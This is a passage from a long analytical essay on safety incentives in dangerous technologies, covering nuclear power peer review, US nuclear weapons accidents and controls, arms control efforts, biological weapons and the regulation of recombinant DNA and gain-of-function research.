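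Soon after the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The FAA still let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

### Nuclear operators who inspected one another

US nuclear operators created a way to penalize poor safety before it causes an accident. Within nine months of the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Its teams include staff on loan from other operators, and they grade each plant from 1 (the best) to 5. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shares them with the heads of the other companies, and the industry's own insurer uses them in setting premiums. A manager who neglects maintenance can therefore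 face embarrassment and higher insurance premiums within a couple of years, even if nothing breaks.

In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees argued that this peer pressure needed a regulator behind it. INPO had complained for years about the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that control-room operators slept on duty. INPO then told the company's board that senior management was to blame, and the chief executive left.

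Emergency shutdowns at US reactors became much rarer over the next two decades. INPO's contribution to this decline is hard to measure because the NRC tightened its rules after the same accident, and every US operator joined INPO, so there were no non-members to compare with.

The operators also had more reason to help one another than most rivals do. Another serious accident anywhere in the country could have closed all their plants. Most operators were local monopolies in 1979, so a company lost no customers by teaching an operator in another state how to run a reactor safely.

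## Nuclear weapons programmes

The people who build and guard nuclear weapons do not face most of the pressures that kept reactor owners careful. A bomber wing loses no sales after an accident, pays no insurance premiums and can often keep a near miss secret. But an accidental explosion could kill its own crews or start a war that would destroy their country. American archives, which are much more open than Soviet ones, show how officials weighed these dangers against speed and readiness.

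### The race against Germany

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, grew out of a fear that Germany would build one first. In December 1938, a German chemist had discovered fission, the splitting of atoms that powers the bomb. Otto Frisch, a refugee physicist who helped launch the British programme, later said he kept working on the bomb because the idea was fairly obvious and some German scientists had probably had it too.

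According to the Nuclear Museum, Germany had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed, and it never turned its research into an industrial programme. The United States did not know this, and in autumn 1943 it set up the Alsos Mission, a team of soldiers and scientists who followed Allied troops across Europe looking for evidence of a German bomb project. In November 1944 they found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind in reactor research. According to the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*, Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, noted that the discovery came eight months before the first American test.

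*Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) argues that the Manhattan Project's main effect was to bring nuclear weapons forward, perhaps by a decade, because of a race that did not exist. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) argues that it was still reasonable to race. Germany had political support for the work earlier than the United States did, and it spent more on its V-2 rocket than the Americans spent on the bomb. Half of the German nuclear physicists whose work other scientists cited before 1933 had emigrated, but nobody abroad could be sure that the rest would fail. The two views are compatible, because a reasonable decision can turn out to have been unnecessary. The delay in checking on the German programme is harder to defend, since the Alsos Mission began more than a year after Germany had lost interest in a wartime bomb.

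The discovery in Strasbourg did not stop the work. According to the CERN Courier, few people at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, questioned whether to continue as Germany neared defeat, although they knew Japan lacked the resources to make a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left in late 1944. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, warns that the story is more complicated than popular accounts, which present Rotblat as the one scientist who resigned on principle.

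*“Always” the target?* (Makhijani, 1995) describes how military planners were looking towards the Pacific while the scientists raced against Germany. In April 1945 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, told the secretary of war that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan". Money also mattered. In March 1945 James Byrnes, the director of war mobilisation, had warned President Roosevelt that the cost was approaching $2 billion and that failure would bring a relentless investigation. Officials who face such an investigation have a reason to finish a weapon even if its original purpose has gone.

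American planners misjudged their rivals again after the war. Besides the missile gap, there was a "bomber gap" in the mid-1950s. Belfield writes that intelligence estimates put the Soviet long-range bomber fleet in the hundreds, and that the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500. The Soviet Union had 30 M-4 bombers in 1956 and only ever made 93. The United States would have wanted many bombers anyway, so the bad estimates explain only part of the build-up. Planners also underestimated the Soviet Union. According to Houghton, they expected the first Soviet atomic bomb in 1953 at the earliest, and it came almost four years sooner, so it would also have been wrong to assume that every rival was slower than it looked.

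### The calculation about the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller noticed that a nuclear explosion might heat air or sea water enough to make the atoms in it fuse. If the fusion released enough energy to make the surrounding air or water fuse too, the reaction could spread around the world. Robert Oppenheimer, who later led Los Alamos, took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton recalled thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity.

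The physicists compared the energy that burning air would gain with the energy it would lose. Nitrogen fusion heats the air, while hot electrons radiate energy away, so the fire can spread only if the gain is larger than the loss. The physicists deliberately exaggerated the gain by assuming that nitrogen reacts far more readily than they had reason to expect. The loss was still larger at every temperature. In a version of the calculation written up in 1946, the loss was only about 1.6 times the gain at the highest temperatures, but only bombs much bigger than any then under consideration could have reached those temperatures.

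This argument did not give a probability of disaster. The well-known odds come from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes her account, in which Compton would have stopped the test if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

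Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced the three-in-a-million figure. Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at Los Alamos, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Bethe had earlier written that Buck misunderstood Compton. Kent thinks Compton probably did give Buck the figure, because he never corrected her. If so, it is evidence of how much risk Compton was prepared to accept, but not of how large the risk actually was. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all equals about 7,000 expected deaths, without counting future generations.

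A disaster would have killed the scientists and their families too, and they did investigate before going ahead. But they worked in secret, without outside review, and wanted the bomb to succeed. Ord suggests that a second team could have worked on the problem independently, or that some physicists could have been assigned to argue against the test. He points to the Castle Bravo test of 1954, in which a hydrogen bomb exploded with three times the expected force because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing. The argument that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere was safer in one way, since it only required energy losses to exceed gains under pessimistic assumptions. But an overlooked reaction, like the one in Castle Bravo, could still have undermined it.

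### Weapons that must always work and never go off by accident

A nuclear state wants a bomb that always explodes when ordered and never explodes otherwise. In *The final switch*, Wellerstein (2013) credits this formulation to the journalist Eric Schlosser and notes that the two requirements can conflict.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bomb has one switch that fails to close on 1% of orders and closes by mistake in 1% of crashes. If the designers add a second switch that must also close, and the two fail independently, one crash in 10,000 sets off the bomb instead of one in 100. But the bomb now fails on almost 2% of orders. A commander can see the higher failure rate in tests but may never see the benefit of the second switch, because most commanders never have a crash.

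Crews kept the nuclear core of early bombs separate from the explosives until they needed it, so a crash could not cause a nuclear explosion. In the late 1950s the United States introduced "sealed-pit" weapons, which had the core already inside so that they were ready at once. In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, called the risk of an accidental detonation a "negligible factor". A briefing officer told President Eisenhower that it "approaches zero", according to documents in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014).

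Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the bombs' non-nuclear parts, were less confident. A 1959 Sandia study, apparently by the physicist Carl Carlson, called safety "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages" as long as the weapons had to be ready. Carlson had to get accident data from the armed services, which were reluctant to share it. He argued that they had a selfish reason to be careful, because an accidental explosion could turn the public against nuclear weapons. General Thomas Power, who led Strategic Air Command (SAC), the bomber and missile force, wanted "a point of balance" between safety on one side and reliability and quick reaction on the other.

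### Goldsboro, 1961

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two hydrogen bombs. Each had a yield of about four megatons, more than 250 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The table shows what happened to the bomb that came closer to exploding.

| Part of the bomb | What should set it off | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Safety pins | The crew pull a cord from the cockpit | The twisting aircraft pulled them out |
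| Generator | The bomb leaves the aircraft with its pins out | It supplied power |
| Pressure switches | The bomb falls to the right height | They operated |
| Parachute, timer and batteries | The bomb falls clear of the aircraft | They operated |
| Crush switch | The bomb hits the ground | It sent the firing signal |
| Arm/safe switch | The crew send a 28-volt signal | It stayed on "safe" and blocked the detonation |

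Most of these parts responded the same way to an accident as to an attack. They checked whether the bomb was falling as it would after a deliberate drop, and it fell that way in an accident too once the pins were out. The number of safeguards therefore overstates how safe the bomb was. If five independent safeguards each failed in one accident in ten, all five would fail in one accident in 100,000. But if a violent break-up defeats four of them together in one accident in ten, and the fifth still fails independently at the same rate, all five would fail in one accident in 100.

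The last switch worked as intended, but it was not very dependable. An internal Sandia film mentions more than 30 incidents in which switches of this type operated by mistake. On the second bomb, the shock of landing turned the switch to "armed" but also broke its electrical contacts. That bomb's parachute had not opened, so its high-voltage battery never came on, and the National Security Archive does not think it came close to detonating.

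Safety and readiness were not always opposed. Power had complained in 1959 about the cords that pulled out the pins, because he thought another arrangement would suit his crews better. A programme to remove the cords was already under way when the crash happened, and the engineers who investigated the crash asked for faster removal.

Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara was alarmed by the 1961 accident in North Carolina and told officials in 1963 that only "the failure of two wires to cross" had prevented an explosion. Yet the Strategic Air Command kept armed bombers in the air around the clock until 1968 (Arms Control Wonk, 2013). In 1969 Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer, concluded that the model of bomb involved had never been safe enough for those flights, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina*.

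### Coded locks and safer bombs

A coded lock deals with a different danger, the use of a weapon without permission. In late 1960 members of Congress visited NATO bases in Europe and found American bombs on allied aircraft, protected by little more than a lone American guard. Sandia had a lock that could block a bomb's arming circuit until someone entered a code, and in June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe.

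Commanders worried that the coded lock on a nuclear weapon might jam or that the code might not arrive in time. The US Strategic Air Command (SAC) resisted coded controls for its own forces, and they reached its bombers and missiles gradually, over a decade or more. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote that SAC had set the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977. The Air Force denied this in 2014. The Navy argued that its submarines might lose contact with Washington in a war, and it did not install a system that required a code from outside the submarine until 1997.

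Protection against accidents also came slowly. In the late 1960s, officials set a safety standard that limited the annual chance of an accidental detonation to one in a million for an arsenal of 10,000 or more weapons, according to the National Security Archive. A few years later, Sandia's experts found that they could not predict when a weapon would detonate in some kinds of accident, so they could not tell how unsafe it was. Senior officials decided that further study and gradual replacement were acceptable because no accidental detonation had occurred. The experts objected and named four types of weapon that needed urgent attention. The Defense Department accepted their recommendations in principle in 1979, but Sandia was still worried about the same four types in the late 1980s.

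Sandia responded by surrounding the firing circuit with a barrier that opens only for an unusual pattern of signals, which a fire or a short circuit is very unlikely to produce. Other essential parts are built to fail in a fire before the barrier does. The first bomb with this system entered service in 1977, 16 years after Goldsboro.

Even then, the military sometimes put performance ahead of safety. Some newer warheads contain an explosive that is very hard to set off by accident, but it is heavier for the same power. The Navy chose the older kind for the main warhead of its Trident II missile, because the heavier one would have reduced the missile's range or the number of warheads it could carry. In 1990 a panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell told Congress that the choice should be reconsidered, but the Navy kept the warhead.

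### Sagan's two theories

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used the American nuclear force to compare two theories of accidents. Researchers in the high-reliability school had studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Sagan took their work to imply that an organisation can be nearly free of accidents if its leaders put safety first, provide back-ups for people and equipment, train staff constantly and learn from mistakes. Charles Perrow, in *Normal Accidents* (1984), argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex, so that parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly linked, so that trouble spreads before anyone can stop it.

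Sagan chose a case that should have favoured the first theory. The nuclear force had plenty of money, strict discipline and leaders who badly wanted to avoid an accidental war, and its public record looked excellent. But he found a long series of near misses in the archives.

Several false alarms happened during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the alarm was wired wrongly and sent pilots running to take off in nuclear-armed fighters. The pilots believed a war had started, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them. Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile from Cuba heading for Florida, because a test tape was running on their system just as a satellite came over the horizon.

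Back-up systems could create new dangers. SAC kept a B-52 flying near its missile-warning station at Thule, Greenland, so that the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the station if contact was lost. In January 1968 the bomber caught fire and crashed nearby with four hydrogen bombs on board. If one had detonated, it could have destroyed the station. Commanders would then have lost contact with both the station and the bomber, and might well have mistaken the accident for a Soviet attack.

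Sagan concluded that the second theory explained more of his findings, partly because secrecy and fear of blame kept the organisations from learning. His archival evidence is strong on how near misses happen, but it cannot establish how many there were or how close each came to disaster. Todd La Porte, one of the high-reliability researchers, replied in 1994 that his group had described organisations with unusually good records and had never claimed that good management could nearly eliminate accidents. The near misses could also be seen as successes, since a person or device prevented a disaster each time. That interpretation is more convincing for Volk Field, where an officer understood the mistake, than for Goldsboro, where safety depended on one unreliable type of switch.

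### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed to the United Nations that an international body control the technology. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) compares this proposal, known as the Baruch Plan, with the Soviet response a few days later.

| | Baruch Plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A survey of Soviet resources | A treaty banning atomic weapons |
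| American bombs | The United States gives them up at the end of a staged process | Their owners destroy them within three months |
| Dangerous activities | An international authority owns or manages them | States keep them, and UN committees oversee the treaty |
| Violations | Swift punishment, with no veto in the Security Council | Each state's own law sets the penalties, and the veto remains |

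The American and Soviet plans each required the other side to give up its advantage first. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium supplies while the United States went on making bombs. Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, complained that his country was asking the Soviets to show their only two cards before it decided whether to keep playing. The Soviets also feared that the United States and its allies would dominate any international authority. The Soviet plan would have disarmed the United States almost at once and provided little means of catching anyone who cheated. In December 1946 ten members of the UN commission voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in effect defeated it.

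Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes together made agreement very unlikely. The hardest to remove was a conflict between openness and security. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them which Soviet sites to bomb, at a time when some American generals favoured a preventive attack. Stalin had committed himself in August 1945 to building a bomb. Andrei Gromyko, who had presented the Soviet plan, said 40 years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up.

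American leaders were also too confident and too short-sighted to give up much. Most looked no more than about ten years ahead and expected to keep their nuclear monopoly for much of that time. By mid-1946 the American and Soviet governments were negotiating largely for propaganda.

Stalin seems to have wanted a bomb whatever the Americans did, so for him at least the situation was closer to a prisoner's dilemma than to a coordination game. Zaidi and Dafoe caution that this is only one case and that historians have studied the Soviet side less.

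### Why the test ban held

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They have kept to this agreement, apart from some underground tests that leaked radioactive debris across borders. France and China did not sign. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974, and China until 1980.

Neither the Soviet nor the American government had to let inspectors in to verify the ban, because an explosion in the atmosphere leaves radioactive debris that aircraft can collect beyond a country's borders. The negotiators left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections to distinguish small explosions from earthquakes. The Soviets had offered about three inspections a year, and the Americans wanted seven.

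The signatories also gave up little under the ban. They could keep their bombs and develop new ones through underground tests, and both superpowers did so for more than 25 years. To win over the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Kennedy promised a vigorous underground testing programme and readiness to resume atmospheric tests if the Soviets did. Governments also bore some of the harm from atmospheric testing themselves, because fallout had contaminated milk at home and alarmed voters.

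An informal pause in nuclear testing began in 1958 and ended in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed its tests. Being able to see each other's tests was therefore not enough to make restraint last. By 1963 both sides had completed large series of tests and the Cuban crisis had frightened their leaders, so they had less to lose from a ban and more reason to want one. Nobody could design a similar ban on making bombs, because a bomb factory is much easier to hide than a test in the atmosphere and giving it up is a much greater sacrifice.

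### Good incentives or good luck

No nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. Some people take this as proof that the incentives for safety were adequate, and others attribute it to luck.

The world has gone 80 years without an accidental nuclear detonation. This makes a very high risk unlikely, but it does little to distinguish a risk of 1% a year from one of one in a million. The chance of getting through 80 years without one would have been about 4% if the annual risk had been 4%, and 45% if it had been 1%.

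The Defense Department lists 32 serious American accidents with nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. If each had carried a 5% chance of one, the country would still have had about a one in five chance of avoiding an explosion in all 32. In many of the early cases the bomb had no core and could not have produced a nuclear explosion, so even fewer of the accidents tested the safeguards.

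Fear of an accident led designers to fit the switch that prevented a nuclear explosion at Goldsboro, and led physicists to check whether a test could ignite the air. But it was not enough to make the armed services adopt better protection quickly. The pressure for that came mostly from laboratory engineers, members of Congress and civilian leaders, who did not have to keep the weapons ready for use.

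Publicity also mattered. The Goldsboro crash came very close to causing a nuclear explosion, but officials kept the details secret and flights with armed bombers continued. The crashes near Palomares, Spain, in 1966 and at Thule in 1968 scattered plutonium in friendly countries, and the government had to clean it up publicly. The flights stopped after the second crash, though by then missiles had also made them less necessary.

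## Biological research and weapons

In November 1969 the United States gave up its biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. It had refused to give up the atomic bomb on those terms in 1946. Within six years, more than 100 countries had signed the Biological Weapons Convention, and biologists had agreed on limits for research using recombinant DNA, a promising new technique. The Soviet Union also signed the convention, but then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

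### Why the United States stopped alone

The American programme had just reached fruition after 25 years of work when President Nixon ended it, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*. Trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had shown that germs sprayed from an aircraft could infect animals many miles downwind.

American commanders had little use for biological weapons, which take days to make anyone ill and depend on the wind, and they could already answer any attack with nuclear weapons. Nixon (1969), in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, warned of "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences", including global epidemics. He renounced biological weapons but kept chemical weapons, which act faster and over a smaller area, and promised only not to use them first. Both kinds of weapon repelled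 the public, so his decision to keep only one suggests that military usefulness mattered a good deal.

Nixon also had political reasons to end the US biological weapons program. Opponents of the Vietnam War were criticizing the use of tear gas and herbicides there, and in 1968 nerve gas from an Army test site had apparently killed thousands of sheep in Utah. The defense secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review because he expected more criticism, according to documents in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001). The day after the announcement, Nixon had his adviser Henry Kissinger tell White House staff that Lyndon Johnson, the previous president, could not have achieved it. A focus on short-term results usually weakens safety, but Nixon could take credit for this decision immediately.

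The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson also argued against biological weapons on grounds of cost. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, he recalls an officer at Fort Detrick, the Army's biological weapons centre, telling him that anthrax would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson saw this as a reason not to develop it, because a rich country should want the most destructive weapons to be too expensive for anyone else. The Harvard Crimson's *Scientists Consider and Act on Dangers* (1966) attributes a similar argument to him, so he did not think of it only in hindsight.

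On this reasoning, the United States did better to stop its germ weapons program even if the Soviet Union carried on, because the weapons added little to its power and poorer countries could learn from its research how to make them. It therefore faced neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a coordination game. The argument would not have persuaded a country without nuclear weapons. It is unclear how much this reasoning influenced Nixon, although Meselson sent Kissinger studies of the weapons' high risk and limited usefulness.

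The United States destroyed nearly all of its stockpile over the next three years. According to Wampler, the CIA kept a small collection in violation of the order, including 100 grams of anthrax, until a Senate committee exposed it in 1975. Nixon had allowed offensive research that was necessary for designing defences, and some of that work stayed secret. Other countries could not easily tell this research from a weapons programme.

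### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins in types or amounts that have no peaceful or protective purpose. The convention does not provide for routine inspections. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused country may have a veto.

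The Soviet government opposed inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, and the United States gave up little by signing without them because it had already renounced the weapons. Inspections would have been difficult anyway, because vaccine factories and weapons factories use similar equipment and a country can grow a new stock from a single vial. Unlike an atmospheric nuclear test, a fermentation tank leaves no trace that other countries can detect.

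Soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, Soviet leaders created Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made medicines. Biopreparat and the military's laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people at their peak. They worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, and tried to breed bacterial strains that antibiotics could not kill.

Wampler suggests that American secrecy helped motivate the Soviet programme, since the CIA's hidden stock and the classified defensive research made it look as if the United States had never stopped. That may explain why the Soviet programme continued, but the CIA's stock became public only after Biopreparat had started. Soviet biologists also had reasons to support the work, because their field had suffered decades of political interference and was short of money. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, won funds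 for it by telling the leadership that modern genetics could produce new weapons.

The full scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme stayed hidden until Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the Biopreparat institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. In formal models, restraint breaks down when one side can hide its progress for long enough, and the 17 years of Soviet secrecy were long enough. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed and ordered it to end, but Russia never opened its main military laboratories to British and American inspectors.

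In July 2001 the United States rejected a proposal to add monitoring to the Biological Weapons Convention. According to Wampler, the Bush administration doubted that monitoring would catch violators and worried that it would expose American defensive research and companies' trade secrets. When the treaty was signed in 1972, the biotechnology industry barely existed, so there were few companies to object to monitoring.

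### Sverdlovsk, 1979

In early April 1979, people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, began dying of what looked like pneumonia. An autopsy about a week later revealed anthrax. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and KGB officers took away hospital records.

American intelligence agencies suspected a leak from a military laboratory in the city but could not prove it. Meselson examined the Soviet account in the 1980s and found it plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he took a team to the city and disproved the account.

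Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept notes and tissue samples hidden from the KGB. The samples showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria, whereas infected meat would mainly have damaged the gut. Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist on the team, interviewed survivors and families to find out where each patient had been during the day on Monday 2 April. Most had been in a narrow strip that ran about four kilometres south from the military site to the edge of the city. Sheep and cattle had died in villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away, and weather records showed that the wind had blown along it that day.

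Meselson and colleagues published these findings in *Science* in 1994. They identified 77 patients, of whom 66 had died, and calculated that the site might have released less than a gram of spores. The reason for the leak is less certain. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, gave a second-hand account that workers had removed a clogged filter from a drying machine and did not log the removal, so the next shift started the machine without a filter.

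If the account is true, a replacement filter would have prevented the leak at very little cost. But the people who ran the site could hide a failure from voters, courts and foreign governments, and most of the dead were neighbours who did not know what the site made. After the accident, the military moved anthrax production to Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, and expanded it.

### Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and colleagues objected that the bacterium might escape and spread cancer. Berg postponed the experiment.

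In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists asked researchers everywhere to hold off on experiments that would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or that would insert DNA from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, in California, and replaced most of the pause with conditions. Experiments that seemed more dangerous required more secure laboratories, and for riskier work researchers also had to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits.

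In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these conditions into guidelines for the research it funded, and they lasted for half a century. In August 2026 the agency proposed a replacement that would cover all biological hazards and reduce paperwork for low-risk research, according to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026).

Several circumstances made the pause easier to agree on. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and their leaders knew one another. Many American groups depended on money from the NIH, which could enforce the rules by withholding grants. The pause lasted only seven months and applied to everyone, so no laboratory expected to lose a discovery to a rival by waiting. There was also little commercial money in the field. Stanford and the University of California applied for a patent on the technique in late 1974, but Genentech, the first major company to use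 it, was not founded until 1976. Berg later wrote that a similar agreement would be much harder to reach now that so many biologists work for companies.

Critics, including the historian Susan Wright, have argued that the scientists defined the risks narrowly to keep control over how they were managed. The organisers left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda and concentrated on laboratory accidents, which biologists could claim to be able to prevent themselves. The scientists also had reason to fear outside control. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the work at Harvard and MIT for several months. Members of Congress proposed national laws the following year, but biologists lobbied against them and none passed.

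The scientists seem to have handled the narrow question of safety well. Nobody has traced an epidemic to the experiments they worried about, and the NIH relaxed its rules from 1978 as evidence of safety built up. Leaving out weapons looks worse in retrospect. Several Soviet biologists attended the meeting, at a time when Biopreparat was beginning to use the new genetics for weapons.

### Experiments that make pathogens more dangerous

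In 2011 two laboratories, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, announced that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets. H5N1 has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads from person to person. The researchers wanted to learn which mutations would let it do so. Experiments that give a pathogen new or stronger abilities are called *gain-of-function* research. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* reported that bird flu researchers voluntarily halted such work for a year and that the US government issued new rules soon afterwards.

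| Year | US government action | Main work affected |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Pause in funding | Experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious |
| 2017 | Funding resumes, with special review by the health department | Work expected to create a more dangerous version of a potential pandemic pathogen |
| 2024 | Broader rules for universities and funders | A longer list of pathogens and experiments |
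| 2025 | Executive order suspends funding | Any work that might be "dangerous gain-of-function" research |
| 2026 | Ban on funding, with independent review of borderline cases | Dangerous work on any biological agent |

The 2014 pause followed accidents at federal laboratories, including one that may have exposed dozens of workers to live anthrax. Permanent rules did not replace it until December 2017, six years after the bird flu dispute began. Klotz and Koblentz thought the principles behind those rules were reasonable but the review process was too weak. One weakness was that the agency paying for a project decided whether to send it for review. The health department's panel reviewed only a handful of projects in its first years. It never reviewed an NIH grant that supported work on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, because the NIH had judged that the rules did not cover the work.

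After the COVID-19 pandemic, the government widened the rules, though less than it had first proposed, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long called for tighter control, gave the new version an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024), but regretted that the public would not get detailed information about the risky projects. Universities had a year to prepare, until 6 May 2025, according to the U.S. Government's *Implementation Guidance for the United States Government Policy for Oversight* (2024). The day before that deadline, President Trump signed an executive order to replace the rules.

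The order required the NIH and other agencies to suspend potentially dangerous work until a new policy was ready. The policy was due within four months but took more than a year. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese article on the dispute over the policy, reports that the suspension covered 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) names seven outcomes, such as making an agent more contagious or helping it escape a vaccine. Agencies may not fund an experiment that has a substantial risk of producing one of these outcomes and could seriously harm society. If an experiment only might have these effects, a single independent body reviews it and advises the funding agency, which previously judged its own projects alone.

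Agencies were due to issue detailed guidance by mid-November 2026, and universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees. The suspension continues until the guidance and the independent body are in place. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, Lipsitch said the policy could be anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", depending on how agencies apply it. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology expects the ban to hold back work on infectious diseases, and that one of its officers would rather see money go into safer facilities and training.

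Private research is the largest gap, and closing it would take a new law. An organisation that takes no federal money receives only "strong encouragement" to follow the policy, though ignoring it could count against a later application for funds. A university with federal grants, by contrast, must report each year on its privately funded work with dangerous pathogens.

### What researchers, universities and funders stand to lose

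A virologist who makes a pathogen more dangerous may get an important paper out of it. She and her colleagues are the people most likely to catch the pathogen, so she has a good reason to wear protective equipment. But if it caused a pandemic, almost none of the harm would fall on her or on her university, which receives part of the grant for its overheads. In 1977 a strain of influenza that had vanished in the 1950s reappeared almost unchanged and spread around the world. It probably came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, and no institution has paid for the harm.

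The 2026 policy gives researchers more to lose. They must state in writing whether their work might be dangerous, and those who fail to report it can lose federal funding for up to five years. The independent body may audit up to 25% of the statements that a project is safe.

Suppose a laboratory depends on a single four-year grant and an audit always exposes undeclared work. Hiding the danger costs the laboratory up to 1.25 years of funding on average, leaving aside penalties for fraud. Declaring it delays the work by about three months, and the laboratory loses the whole grant if the reviewers refuse. The laboratory therefore does better to be honest only if the chance of refusal is below about 25%, so the researchers with the most dangerous projects have the strongest reason to hide them. A university has many grants at risk and may be punished for a researcher's violation, so it has a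 much stronger incentive to check.

Funding agencies can be too cautious, whereas the US drug regulator hurried because a late decision was easier to see than a bad one. Since COVID-19, a funder of virus research has had more to fear from a visible scandal than from delaying a treatment, because nobody can identify the future patients it would help. The suspension of tuberculosis studies may be an example of this excessive caution.

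How strict a funder should be depends on the size of the risk, and estimates of that differ enormously. In 2014 Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that a year of such work in one laboratory has a 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. If the higher probability is right and a pandemic would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people, each laboratory-year would cause 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths on average. Ron Fouchier, who led the Dutch experiment, put the chance for his own laboratory at less than once in 33 billion years. He gave much more weight to its own safeguards, while Lipsitch and Inglesby relied on the accident records of other high-security laboratories. Records of past accidents seem the safer guide because they include mistakes nobody planned for, but few of those accidents involved viruses like his.

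### Verification, numbers and money

Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could inspect the other's laboratories in the 1970s, yet the United States gave up its biological weapons while the Soviet Union expanded its own. A government that already thought the weapons were against its interests could therefore show restraint without inspections. Inspections might have exposed or deterred a government that still wanted the weapons.

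A small number of competitors and a lack of commercial money helped scientists agree on precautions at Asilomar, but the same conditions did not stop the Soviet Union from violating the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet weapons program Biopreparat had no shareholders and, in its leaders' view, only one important rival. Gain-of-function research involves far more laboratories than recombinant DNA research did in 1974, in countries with different rules, and an American ban may send some of it abroad.

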